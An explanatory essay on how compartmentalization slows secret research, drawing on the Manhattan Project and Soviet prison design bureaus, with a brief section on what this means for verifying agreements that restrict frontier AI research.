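# What compartmentalization costs secret research programs, from the Manhattan Project to AI

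## What compartmentalization is and how it could slow research

Compartmentalization means dividing a program's information so that staff in one part cannot see what staff in another part know. Governments use it in weapons research and intelligence work, and some companies use it to guard trade secrets. It usually works through the need-to-know rule, which gives people only the information their task requires. This rule is separate from a clearance, which is an official finding that someone is trustworthy enough to handle secrets up to a certain level. In the United States, people may read a classified document only if they hold the required clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the document for their job. So two physicists with identical clearances who work in the same building may be barred from discussing their work with each other.

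External secrecy means keeping information from everyone outside a program, whose members may still talk freely among themselves. Suppose five teachers are writing a final exam. With only external secrecy, they sit together in a locked room, share drafts and tell nobody outside what the questions are. If the school also compartmentalizes the work, each teacher writes one question alone and hands it to the principal without seeing the other four. This is safer against leaks, since a careless teacher can give away only one question. But the exam is more likely to end up with two questions on the same topic, or with a question whose wording gives away the answer to another.

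A covert project hides its existence or purpose from rivals, regulators or inspectors, so it has to disguise its buildings, purchases and hiring as well as its results. US nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1950s were secret but not covert, because their existence and purpose were publicly known. The capability penalty is how much slower or weaker a program is than it would be without concealment. Restricting what colleagues can share with each other is only one possible source of that penalty.

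### How division can slow research

Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on classification at the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, lists many drawbacks of secrecy. Much of the list concerns separating a field from the rest of science, but some of it applies equally to separating groups within a program. The plainest example is duplicated work, because people who cannot learn that a colleague has solved a problem will solve it again.

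When compartmentalization keeps people from combining ideas, the loss is harder to see. An internal CIA study (1977) looked at the agency's codeword compartments, which held intelligence that even people with high clearances needed separate approval to read. Intelligence analysis differs from laboratory research, but both depend on combining facts that different people hold. The study found that basic information about lasers had lain unused in the intelligence agencies, with nobody aware of it, until someone made a concerted effort to look. It also found analysts who could have used aerial and satellite photographs but never asked for them because they didn't know they were available. Under need-to-know rules, someone has to decide in advance who needs what information, and in research that is often a guess. Quist points out that nobody can predict who will make the next advance, and that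 the missing piece may come from another field.

Much of the useful communication between scientists is also informal. Quist draws on studies of open laboratories, where news tends to arrive through a "technological gatekeeper", a colleague who keeps up with outside work and passes it on. In classified fields, information moved mostly through written reports, and no such gatekeepers were apparent. Need-to-know rules may be the reason, since they can stop a scientist from discussing a problem with someone in another group who would recognize it. Reports are also a poor way to pass on technique, which people teach best face to face.

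Compartmentalization also makes people wait. The CIA had a fixed number of access slots in two of the US Navy's compartments. By one estimate, the agency's work on electronic signals needed ten times as many slots as it had in one of them. Managers coped by rotating people through the slots, briefing and debriefing them each time. Analysts with access sometimes had to consult a specialist in compartment rules before they could publish. They could also strip the sensitive parts from a report so more people could read it, but that took time and removed an estimated quarter to a third of the content.

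Compartmentalization can also keep people from catching errors. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, gives an example from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programs. CIA analysts sometimes believed that several sources corroborated one another when the reports all came from a single source, who was wrong. The rules protecting that source's identity kept the analysts from finding out, and checking each report more carefully would not have exposed the mistake. Quist suspects that errors like this, which survive because too few qualified people review the work, may be among the most damaging results of classification. A research group can pursue a dead end for longer if nobody in a neighboring group is able to point it out.

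Managers have the same trouble on a larger scale. The CIA study reported that it was difficult to find anyone with access to every compartment, or even anyone who knew that all of them existed. A manager without that overview cannot tell which efforts should merge or which have become pointless. A program can appoint a few people who see everything, like the principal in the second school, but then every question between compartments has to go through them.

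Recruitment and outside criticism suffer mainly from external secrecy, and would suffer even if insiders shared everything. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program after the war, complained in 1949 that scientists were reluctant to join because they expected to lose the chance to publish. A 1970 Defense Department report found that laboratories doing highly classified work had growing difficulty hiring the most capable people. Those who do join work for a smaller audience, and Quist thinks this reduces their motivation, because the respect of peers is a large part of what motivates scientists. Only a few readers, perhaps none of them expert in the exact question, can criticize the work in place of the world's specialists, and compartmentalization reduces their number further.

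### What division can gain

Compartmentalization limits what any one spy, defector or careless employee can give away. How much this helps depends on how soon others would discover the secret on their own. Quist gives the example of nuclear fission. Within a few weeks in March and April 1939, groups in three countries independently worked out roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Hiding such a result delays others only briefly. Engineering details that take years of trial and error to reproduce are better candidates for protection.

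Compartmentalization may also spare people distraction. A machinist with a complete drawing of a part can make it without knowing the theory of the device. This argument is strongest for routine work, where someone has already defined the task, and gets weaker the more people have to figure out what to do.

A less obvious benefit of compartmentalization is that it keeps groups independent. Groups that can watch one another tend to copy whoever is ahead, and if the leader's approach fails, they all fail. Suppose three approaches each have an independent 40% chance of working. If the groups stay separate and each tries a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, compared with 40% if all three settle early on the same approach. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile, although someone still has to be able to see more than one group's results.

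In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) ask why secretive agencies have produced radical inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite, when scholars broadly agree that openness inside an organization helps it innovate. They explain this with a game between a researcher and a manager who may want exactly the same things. Testing a controversial idea carries a political cost *k* for whoever takes responsibility for the test, and deploying the result carries a further cost *c*. The other player bears only a fraction *x* of each. Let λ be the chance that the test goes well enough for the manager to deploy, and *V* the expected value of the innovation if so. The manager approves an open test only if λ(*V* − *c*) > *k*. A researcher who runs the test in secret also bears *k*, but can leave most of the deployment cost to the manager, and so goes ahead if λ(*V* − *xc*) > *k*.

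With the invented values *V* = 10, *c* = 6, *k* = 1, *x* = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, the manager expects 0.8 from a test that costs 1 and refuses it, while the researcher expects 1.76 and proceeds. If the test succeeds, the manager approves the project. Joseph and Poznansky trace the first American reconnaissance satellite to this mechanism. They also trace MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, to it, which suggests that the mechanism can let bad projects through as well as good ones. Their model covers only walls between a team and its boss, not walls between two teams building parts of the same machine. They also allow that even secretive agencies may share information widely once an idea has survived its first tests.

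### Why the cost is hard to measure

The capability penalty is the difference between how a program performed and how it would have performed without compartmentalization, which no one can observe. No government has built the same weapon once with compartmentalization and once without it. Researchers can compare secret programs with open ones, but the two tend to differ in more than secrecy. Many secret programs get priority for money and talent, so one that finishes quickly may still have lost a lot of time to compartmentalization and made up for it with a larger budget. Others have relied on prisoners, isolated towns or smuggled equipment, so compartmentalization may explain little of their slowness.

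Quist reports that American government and industry spent about $5.2 billion on classification in fiscal year 2000. Spending figures can include safes, couriers and the salaries of classification officers, but not the research delays that can result when two engineers never discuss their work.

The remaining evidence is testimony, and the people who testify have interests. Scientists want to publish and dislike asking permission, while security officers owe their jobs to the rules. Quist reports that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, claimed the best scientists would leave the weapons laboratories if the country stopped nuclear testing. True or not, the warning was also an argument for continuing the tests. A 1946 report on wartime science, which Quist quotes, made a stronger claim than most: "Our secrecy merely slowed down our own production and decreased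 our time advantage." The evidence in that passage is that enemy scientists often discovered the same techniques themselves, which suggests that the secrecy protected little but doesn't show how much it slowed production.

Surveys can understate how much information compartments withhold. The CIA study gave a questionnaire to 163 employees, and 73% answered that nobody had denied them codeword information. Interviews with people who worked closely with the compartments then revealed the fragmentation and the withheld information. Both findings can be true, because an analyst who does not know that a set of photographs exists cannot report being refused access to them. The formal rules, on the other hand, overstated how restricted analysts were in practice, because determined analysts used personal contacts to get around the compartments.

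### The idea that concealment limits itself

Self-limiting concealment is the hypothesis that hiding weakens a covert project so much that the project fails or was never worth starting. A version of this idea already exists for nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2017) distinguishes four ways states pursue the bomb: hedging, sprinting, sheltering behind a stronger state, and hiding. He told MIT News in 2017 that the pressure to hide helps everyone else, because hiding "forces inefficiencies into the process". In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he adds that most hiders get caught, such as Libya, Iraq and Syria, though South Africa shows that success is possible.

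Applied to research behind walls, the hypothesis needs three premises:

1. Hiding a project requires compartmentalization.
2. Compartmentalization slows research substantially.
3. The slowdown is large enough to defeat the purpose of the project.

Joseph and Poznansky make the case for the first. An organization with foreign enemies has to assume that some of its people may be spies and that others may one day leak whole archives, so it limits what each of them can reach. But an organization can also protect a secret by keeping the group small instead of dividing it, in which case the work suffers from having too few people. Strict secrecy doesn't always require internal divisions, either. Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory of the Manhattan Project, kept strict secrecy toward the outside while its scientists talked fairly freely among themselves.

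Many mechanisms support the second premise, but they don't establish how large the slowdown would be. "Substantially" could mean 10% or a factor of three, and for some kinds of work the gains from dividing the work might offset part of the loss.

The third is the most demanding, because a slow project can still succeed. Suppose a project would take 24 months with free internal discussion and would run a 4% risk of exposure each month. Its chance of finishing unexposed is 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. If compartmentalization halves the monthly risk but stretches the work to 36 months, the chance rises to 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. In this invented case, the hider is better off despite a 50% slowdown, and compartmentalization would have to roughly double the project's length before it stopped improving the chance of finishing unexposed. Concealment limits itself sooner if the project is in a race, since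 a result that arrives a year after a rival's may be worth nothing.

These premises matter for proposals to limit autonomous AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, including research. If states or companies agreed to such limits, someone would have to check for hidden violations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reviewed 28 mechanisms for policing a ban on certain AI research and judged that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that people are a useful source of information because large groups find it hard to collude without someone talking, and developing a leading AI model has taken large groups. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.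 They also note that a project could counter this by involving only a few people and vetting and watching them closely.

Compartmentalization is another countermove, and it could work well against whistleblowers. An engineer who sees only one component may not know that the project breaks any rule, and so would have nothing to report. If compartmentalization barely slows a project, a violator can easily use it to weaken the best available means of detection, and inspectors will have to rely on tracking chips and data centers. If it slows the project a lot, the violator has to choose between being slow and being easier to catch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists a small part of this as an open research question: how much the rules for secure facilities slow down government projects.

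## The Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Civilian scientists started the work. The US Army took over in 1942 and appointed General Leslie Groves, who had been running all Army construction, to lead it. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that the project employed 160,000 people in 39 states and Canada at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were helping to make. Defenders of compartmentalization point out that the project took less than three years under Groves, but critics, including some of its own physicists, say it could have finished a year or more sooner.

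### Groves's rules and his reasons

Groves inherited the basic policy. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces it to June 1940, when the government's uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that organized military research. From then on, the uranium researchers had to strictly compartmentalize their information and get clearances for everyone they employed. Groves applied the policy to a far larger workforce and brought security under his own control. His counterintelligence staff eventually had eleven branch offices across the country.

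In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security. The project was hiring thousands of people from almost every background, and its leaders assumed that enemy governments, and perhaps the Soviet Union, would eventually hear of it and send spies. They also feared that Germany would speed up its own work if it learned how serious the American effort was.

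Groves wanted compartmentalization to keep scientists focused as well as to guard against spies. He thought that scientists who could look into other groups' problems would waste time satisfying their curiosity, when the project existed to make one product. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History sums up the instruction to most of the staff as "Stick to your knitting!" If Groves was right, compartmentalization did not reduce what the project could achieve and may even have increased it.

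The long distances between the project's sites did much to keep information separate. The plants that processed uranium were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the reactors that made plutonium were at Hanford in Washington State, and much of the reactor research took place at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Inside the sites, guards checked badges that showed which areas a person could enter. Groves also gave many of his orders orally because, as he explained in an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, anything on paper became a "security hazard". The shortage of documents for spies to copy also left colleagues with little to read.

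Even so, Groves put speed ahead of security when the two conflicted. The National Counterintelligence Center gives the example of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theoretical physicist Groves chose to direct the bomb laboratory. Oppenheimer had Communist friends and relatives, and in June 1943 an Army investigator concluded that he might still have ties to the party. Groves considered Oppenheimer essential and ordered his clearance anyway.

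Groves also had a standing instruction that anyone who thought something was about to delay the bomb, even by a day, should bypass all channels and telephone him. This was a sensible safeguard against the harm his own rules could do. But it could work only for people who understood enough of the project to recognize a delay, and the rules kept most of the staff from understanding that much.

### The exception at Los Alamos

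Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs and worked under looser rules. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) gave him two duties that could conflict: to reach the project's goals as early as possible, and to maintain secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists could not solve the hard problems without talking to one another, so he held a weekly colloquium where they discussed the whole laboratory's work. Staff with white badges could attend, while those with blue badges learned only what their jobs required.

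In exchange, the scientists accepted isolation from everyone else. They lived behind fences on a remote mesa, and censors read their mail. Richard Feynman had joined the project as a graduate student and became a group leader at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that the censors once returned one of his letters because it contained the decimal expansion of a fraction, which looked like a code. Security inside the fence was much more casual. The laboratory at first kept its secrets in wooden filing cabinets, and Feynman showed that he could pull the papers out through a gap in the bottom without touching the lock.

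The free discussion was useful. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, wanted somebody to argue with, and Feynman got his promotion partly because he told Bethe when he thought an idea was wrong. Niels Bohr later sought Feynman out for the same reason when he visited. On a visit from Chicago, Enrico Fermi interrupted Feynman's description of a complicated calculation, correctly predicted the result and explained why it had to come out that way, which Feynman had not been able to do. A security officer deciding in advance who needed to know about that calculation might well have left Fermi out.

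Feynman had also seen that a newcomer could help a group that worked alone. Before he moved to Los Alamos, his supervisor at Princeton sent him to Chicago to visit each group and learn about its problem in detail. One group had been stuck on a problem for three months, but solved it in half an hour after Feynman made a suggestion. Feynman is the only source for this story, and it flatters him, so the solution may have taken longer than he said. The trip also shows that scientists with a good enough reason could sometimes travel between sites.

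*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) helps explain why Groves could allow the exception. The uranium bomb used uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It was conceptually simple but required an enormous amount of money and low-skilled labor. Material for the plutonium bomb cost less, but the bomb depended on implosion, squeezing the plutonium with explosives, which posed the hardest conceptual and technical problems. Oak Ridge did most of the industrial work for the uranium bomb, and Los Alamos solved the design problems of the plutonium bomb. So Groves enforced need-to-know most strictly on the routine work and relaxed it for the research.

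The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that strictly compartmentalized research can succeed, because Los Alamos, which had the hardest research problems, did not follow the strict need-to-know rule. In the summer of 1944, the laboratory found that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simpler kind of bomb, and Oppenheimer reorganized most of the laboratory around implosion within weeks. This would probably have been harder if his staff had known nothing of one another's work.

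The bargain covered only conversations inside Los Alamos. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse's research laboratories who came to help Oppenheimer organize Los Alamos, resigned within six weeks in 1943. According to the encyclopedia article *Edward Condon*, Groves had objected when Oppenheimer discussed the work with Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory in Chicago, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. As directors of the project's two main research laboratories, Oppenheimer and Compton probably had as strong a claim as anyone to need each other's information.

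Condon also wrote in his resignation letter that he would be more useful at Westinghouse and that the security measures would leave him depressed and ineffective. Those measures included mail censorship and isolation from the outside world, so his departure is evidence against external secrecy at least as much as against compartmentalization. Either way, Los Alamos lost one of its senior people just as it was starting up.

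### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at the Chicago laboratory, made the most specific claim about the harm the rules did. He opposed compartmentalization but favored keeping results secret from Germany. As Ord recounts, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. In 1939 he pressed Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish on it.

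On December 10, 1945, Szilard told a special Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months, Leviero reported in the *New York Times* (*Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). An Associated Press report on the same hearing gives the delay as "at least 18 months" and adds Szilard's "best guess" that the bomb could have been ready in about the spring of 1944, a little over a year before the first test in July 1945.

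Szilard based the claim on a missed inference. To see that a uranium bomb was practical, someone had to combine an estimate of how much uranium-235 it needed with an estimate of how fast a plant could separate it from ordinary uranium. Szilard testified that the rules kept American scientists from putting "2 and 2" together. Three refugee scientists in Britain, Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Franz Simon, were free to combine the pieces, and their conclusions reached the US government in mid-1941. Szilard thought that the Americans should have reached the same conclusions in the fall of 1940. In that case, he said, they would most likely have had bombs before the Allied invasion of Europe in June 1944.

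The dates only partly fit the claim. Uranium researchers had been under strict compartmentalization since June 1940, so the rule was in force when Szilard says the insight was missed. But the Army was not yet running the project, and Groves did not take command until September 1942. Even if Szilard was right about 1940, the delay is not evidence about Groves's system. The fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941 is also about nine months at most. For the delay to reach eighteen months, the early loss would have had to grow as the project went on, or later losses would have had to add to it.

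It is also unclear whether free discussion would have produced the insight, because historians disagree about what the Americans were missing. Ord writes that the US program did not consider a bomb driven by fast neutrons, the only kind that works with uranium-235, until the British explained it after two years. Gosling writes in the official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), that American physicists already knew in 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, but could not test whether uranium-235 would sustain such a reaction because they had no enriched samples. A conversation might have supplied the missing idea if Ord is right, but in Gosling's account the Americans mainly lacked material, though the British made progress with theory alone.

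Someone then had to act on the conclusion. Britain sent its report on the bomb to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had answered, learned what had happened and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results. Szilard's defenders can count this as information withheld inside the program, and it probably did delay the work somewhat. Ord treats it as the result of a badly run committee with few resources. He calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the work as in the three years before. Open discussion in 1940 might have persuaded the government to spend on that scale sooner, but what happened to the British report suggests that a correct conclusion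 was not enough to make officials act.

As a second example, Szilard told the senators that security rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, and that the Canadians then developed a better process. The Americans clearly missed something, but working separately may have helped the Canadians find the better process.

Szilard and Groves were both witnesses with a stake in the outcome. Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy, and many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed a bill that Groves supported. Condon was by then scientific adviser to the committee that heard Szilard (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). Szilard and Groves also disliked each other. Groves had kept Szilard under surveillance during the war, even after security officers recommended stopping because they had found nothing. In July 1945,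 while Szilard was circulating a petition about the bomb, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

The committee's chairman had an Army captain send Groves the transcript in case he wanted to rebut it. Groves answered in his memoir, where he argued that need-to-know made people more efficient. His 1954 testimony weakens this defense. He said then that he had not always gotten his way with the scientists, and that Oppenheimer was no worse than the others at following the strict security rules. If the leading scientists often ignored the rules, then the rules did less harm than they would have if followed as written, but Groves also can't credit strict obedience for the project's speed.

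### The Navy's route to enriched uranium

Secrecy also restricted what two military services could share, as in the case of Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory. Abelson was enriching uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235, by liquid thermal diffusion. He ran a liquid uranium compound through the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. The slightly lighter molecules tended to gather near the hot surface and rise, so workers could draw off enriched liquid at the top. The Navy wanted the uranium to power submarines.

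President Roosevelt had instructed the Army's bomb project to leave the Navy out. According to Gosling, Groves was not up to date on Abelson's progress in enriching uranium for the Navy when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in late April 1944. Oppenheimer suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into the Army's electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which would then have less enrichment left to do. Groves quickly saw the value of the idea and sent a team to inspect the Navy's equipment. The Army then built its own thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, next to a power station that could supply the steam.

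Compartmentalization explains only part of the delay in using Abelson's method, because the men at the top had known about it for years. The uranium committee had evaluated it in 1940. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, received reports on it in 1942 and decided that it would take too long to help. A review in early 1943 concluded that it should not replace the Army's gaseous diffusion process. Compartmentalization accounts for at most the little over a year between that review and Oppenheimer's letter, when nobody in the Army project was following the Navy's work closely.

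Even that year was partly due to another cause. Ord writes that the Americans tried thermal diffusion so late because it cannot enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade. They needed to realize that each method works best over a different range of enrichment and that they could chain several together, which by his account occurred to them only very late in the war. Groves already oversaw the Army's own gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants, so no security rule stopped him from thinking of chaining those two. He wrote in his memoir that he would have started the thermal diffusion plant much sooner, and made it bigger, if he had appreciated its possibilities.

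Still, it was Oppenheimer who thought of using Abelson's product as feed, and he depended on the uranium plants for his material and had recent news of what Abelson could do. Bush and Conant had judged the method as a rival to the Army's processes, and they had good reason to reject it as one. If more people had known about the method, someone might have thought of using its product as feed earlier. Compartmentalization probably did cause a delay, but only of months in one stage of enrichment, and the Army's poor judgment of the method was partly to blame.

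### The danger at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, the need-to-know rules could have killed people. The staff were learning to purify uranium-235 and were supposed to measure how much of it their samples contained. Los Alamos sent written instructions, but Feynman recalls that the staff never got the measurement right. The physicist Emilio Segrè decided he had to go and watch them work. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, and gave in only when Segrè insisted.

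As he walked through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they did. If enough uranium-235 gathers in one place, a chain reaction starts and releases a burst of radiation that can kill everyone nearby. The Army had considered this danger and dismissed it, because a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman recalled that in water, a tenth or even a hundredth of that amount would be enough to start a chain reaction.

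The physicists at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons but did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the workers who stored it did not know what would happen if they put too many containers together. Neither group knew it needed to ask the other anything, so no request for information could have gone through the proper channels. Segrè discovered the danger only because he was visiting Oak Ridge for another reason.

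Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much material could safely collect in one place and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain the results. Feynman found more danger than Segrè had reported, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to tell the staff only which rules to follow. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow safety rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain them. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. After Feynman's talk, the engineers set up their own groups to do the calculations and redesigned the plants.

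So the Army could waive the rule in minutes once somebody with enough authority asked. Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up without the warning. He was exaggerating if he meant anything like a bomb, but an accident could well have killed workers and stopped the plant. The episode itself probably delayed the project very little. Compartmentalization can create a small chance of a very large loss, and that risk won't show in the record of a program that happened to avoid the accident.

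### Feynman's computing group

Feynman's story about his computing group gives the best figures. To predict how much energy an implosion bomb would release, Los Alamos needed more arithmetic than people with desk calculators could do. Stanley Frankel, a physicist in the theoretical group, worked out how to split the calculation into steps for IBM's punched-card business machines, which added, multiplied and sorted. The operators were young soldiers the Army had picked from high schools for their engineering ability. It housed them in barracks and told them nothing about what the numbers meant.

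In their first nine months, the soldiers finished three problems. Oppenheimer then persuaded the security office to let Feynman explain the purpose of the work, and the soldiers were thrilled to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. In the next three months, Feynman says, they finished nine problems. That is nine times the earlier rate, which he rounds up to "nearly ten times as fast".

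Other figures for the same group are lower. Later in the same talk, Feynman recalls a colleague saying that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, which would make the gain a little under sixfold. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the time per calculation fell from three months to under three weeks, a gain of somewhat more than fourfold. Feynman was speaking some thirty years after the war, so exaggeration through retelling could explain the difference.

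Other changes besides the lecture may have contributed to the gain. Frankel had become so absorbed in making the machines do clever things that he had stopped supervising, and at one point he had a machine printing tables of arctangents that nobody needed. Feynman replaced him. The operators had presumably also gotten better at the unfamiliar work. And the group began running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors. If it had previously run them one at a time, this alone could have doubled or tripled its output without finishing any single problem sooner. Dividing by two or three reduces the ninefold gain to a factor of 3 to 4.5, and the sixfold gain to a factor of 2 to 3. The lecture, the new supervisor and the operators' practice would together account for that remainder.

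This division may give the lecture too little credit, because the operators might never have thought of better methods without it. For example, when a wrong number got into a deck of fifty cards, the group used to go back and repeat the work. The operators noticed that an error spread only to nearby cards in each cycle. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake, which went through the machines faster, and used it to correct the full deck without stopping the main run. People who see the cards only as numbers to punch have little reason to look for a shortcut like this.

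The episode also counts against Groves's argument about distraction. Frankel did waste time on his own curiosity, as Groves feared, but he was playing with the machine in front of him and didn't need anyone else's secrets. The soldiers knew almost nothing about the project and worked slowly until they learned more.

A doubling or tripling would still be a large effect for one lecture. But it applies to one small group, and it would have sped up the whole project only when the rest of the laboratory was waiting for that group's results, as it sometimes was. Shortly before the first test, for example, the group had about a month to calculate the energy release of the final design, and it succeeded by dropping every other problem and working extra shifts.

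### What the secrecy bought

Counterintelligence agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached people who were not supposed to have it, or roughly one for every hundred people employed at the peak. Most of these leaks came from careless talk. There were also about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. The case counts come from the project's official history, as summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

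The number of investigations is a poor measure of damage. In 1943 the agents looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the terrible energy in uranium-235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless. They had some reason to check, because one of Groves's principles was to publish nothing that might draw attention to any part of the project, even if it gave away no vital fact, according to the memoir excerpt in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025).

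According to the official history, people guarded information mainly out of patriotism, loyalty to the soldiers and an understanding of why surprise mattered. Need-to-know could weaken these motives, because workers who don't know what they are making have less reason to think their work matters. Feynman's soldiers, at least, worked harder once they knew they were contributing to the war.

Despite compartmentalization, at least three people at Los Alamos passed information to Soviet intelligence: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. Fuchs worked among the theorists and knew the implosion design in detail. He gave away much of it, and Soviet scientists used it. Greenglass saw mainly the parts his shop was making and could offer only rough sketches and fragments.

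The contrast between Fuchs and Greenglass supports Groves's need-to-know policy. Where the policy was in force, it limited what a spy could take, and the worst loss came from Los Alamos, where Groves had let scientists talk freely. But with strict compartmentalization, Los Alamos might not have had a working implosion bomb by the summer of 1945. Groves's superiors had told him to save every day he could, and given that priority, losing the design to the Soviet Union, then an ally, was probably better than finishing months later. The trade would look much worse if the government had cared mainly about keeping the bomb from the Soviets.

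There was less to gain from keeping secrets from Germany than Groves could have known. Gosling notes that the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that the Allies did not learn this until 1944. A leak in 1942 might have pushed the German government to try harder, so it was reasonable to guard against one, though we can't tell whether doing so changed anything.

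### How historians judge Groves

Many early histories present Groves as a small-minded officer who got in the scientists' way. Stanley Goldberg, a historian of science who spent years in Groves's papers and interviewed veterans of the project, came to disagree. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), he argues that Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components the bomb required. He told Isenstein that Groves was "a genius at putting large organizations together" who cut an enormous job into manageable pieces and then reassembled them.

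Goldberg is right that accounts by physicists overrate physics. The project spent most of its money on factories, and most of its employees could do their jobs well without knowing what uranium-235 was for. His account also suggests why the project kept working despite being divided. Groves had the overview that the CIA's managers lacked in the study described earlier, and he could order any two parts of the project to cooperate. This worked for problems that reached him, but he could do nothing about the boxes at Oak Ridge until Segrè happened to walk past the uranium solution.

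But putting a large organization together well doesn't show that compartmentalizing it did little harm. On his first day in the job, Groves demanded the highest priority rating in the war economy, and got it after threatening to take the matter to the president. He then funded several enrichment methods at once, in case some failed, and two different kinds of bomb. Spending on this scale could have made up for a lot of time lost to compartmentalization.

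Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) describes a wartime secrecy system that was more improvised and leakier than its legend. The episodes here fit that description. Groves accepted the colloquium, a colonel waived the rule at Oak Ridge after five minutes' thought, and the security office let Feynman brief his soldiers. The people in charge knew that the rules could slow the work and lifted them when someone complained loudly enough, so the project probably lost much less time than it would have under the rules as written. Szilard's estimate of an eighteen-month delay is too high for what he described, a missed insight that would have saved nine months at most. Groves's belief that the rules did no harm is no better supported, and the computing group's experience is evidence against it.

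## Soviet prison design bureaus

A prison design bureau, or sharashka, was a Soviet office where imprisoned scientists and engineers worked under guard by the secret police, mostly on weapons. The system lasted from around 1930 until 1953, the year Stalin died. Its prisoners designed bombers, guns, engines and propellants that the Red Army used against Germany. The guards mainly controlled whom the prisoners could meet and where they could go. Inside a bureau, colleagues could usually discuss the technical work, much as the scientists at Los Alamos could, so the bureaus' success doesn't prove that talented people do good research under any amount of secrecy.

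### How the police recruited engineers

The system grew out of Stalin's campaign against engineers he suspected of disloyalty. In 1928 a court convicted dozens of specialists from the coal-mining town of Shakhty of sabotage, and a year later Stalin told party leaders that every branch of industry had saboteurs like them. Shevyrin, in *Неизвестные страницы судеб ученых особых конструкторских бюро*, reports that the secret police convicted 1,152 engineers of "wrecking" in 1931 alone. Many of them felled trees or dug canals while industry ran short of engineers. By December 1929 the police had already put a group of aircraft designers to work in Moscow's Butyrka prison. A circular in May 1930 extended the practice by requiring officials to put convicted engineers to work on police premises and give them the technical literature and equipment they needed.

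The Great Terror of 1937–38 filled the camps with engineers again. In 1938 Lavrenty Beria, who was about to take over the secret police (by then called the NKVD), created a department for the prison bureaus, and the NKVD searched the camps for people with the right training. Nuriev's *Labour equivalent to a feat* describes the typical route of Vasily Lapshin, a specialist in machining metal. The police arrested him in 1936 after suspecting his sister's husband, a German citizen, of industrial espionage. Lapshin spent two years under investigation, then time in a northern camp, before they sent him to a bureau in Kazan. All the prisoners Nuriev found in the bureaus he studied had been convicted of political crimes.

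An industrial ministry set each bureau's tasks, and the NKVD supplied the chief, the guards and the rules. The chiefs were officers with technical training, but Nuriev writes that many of them understood little of the prisoners' work.

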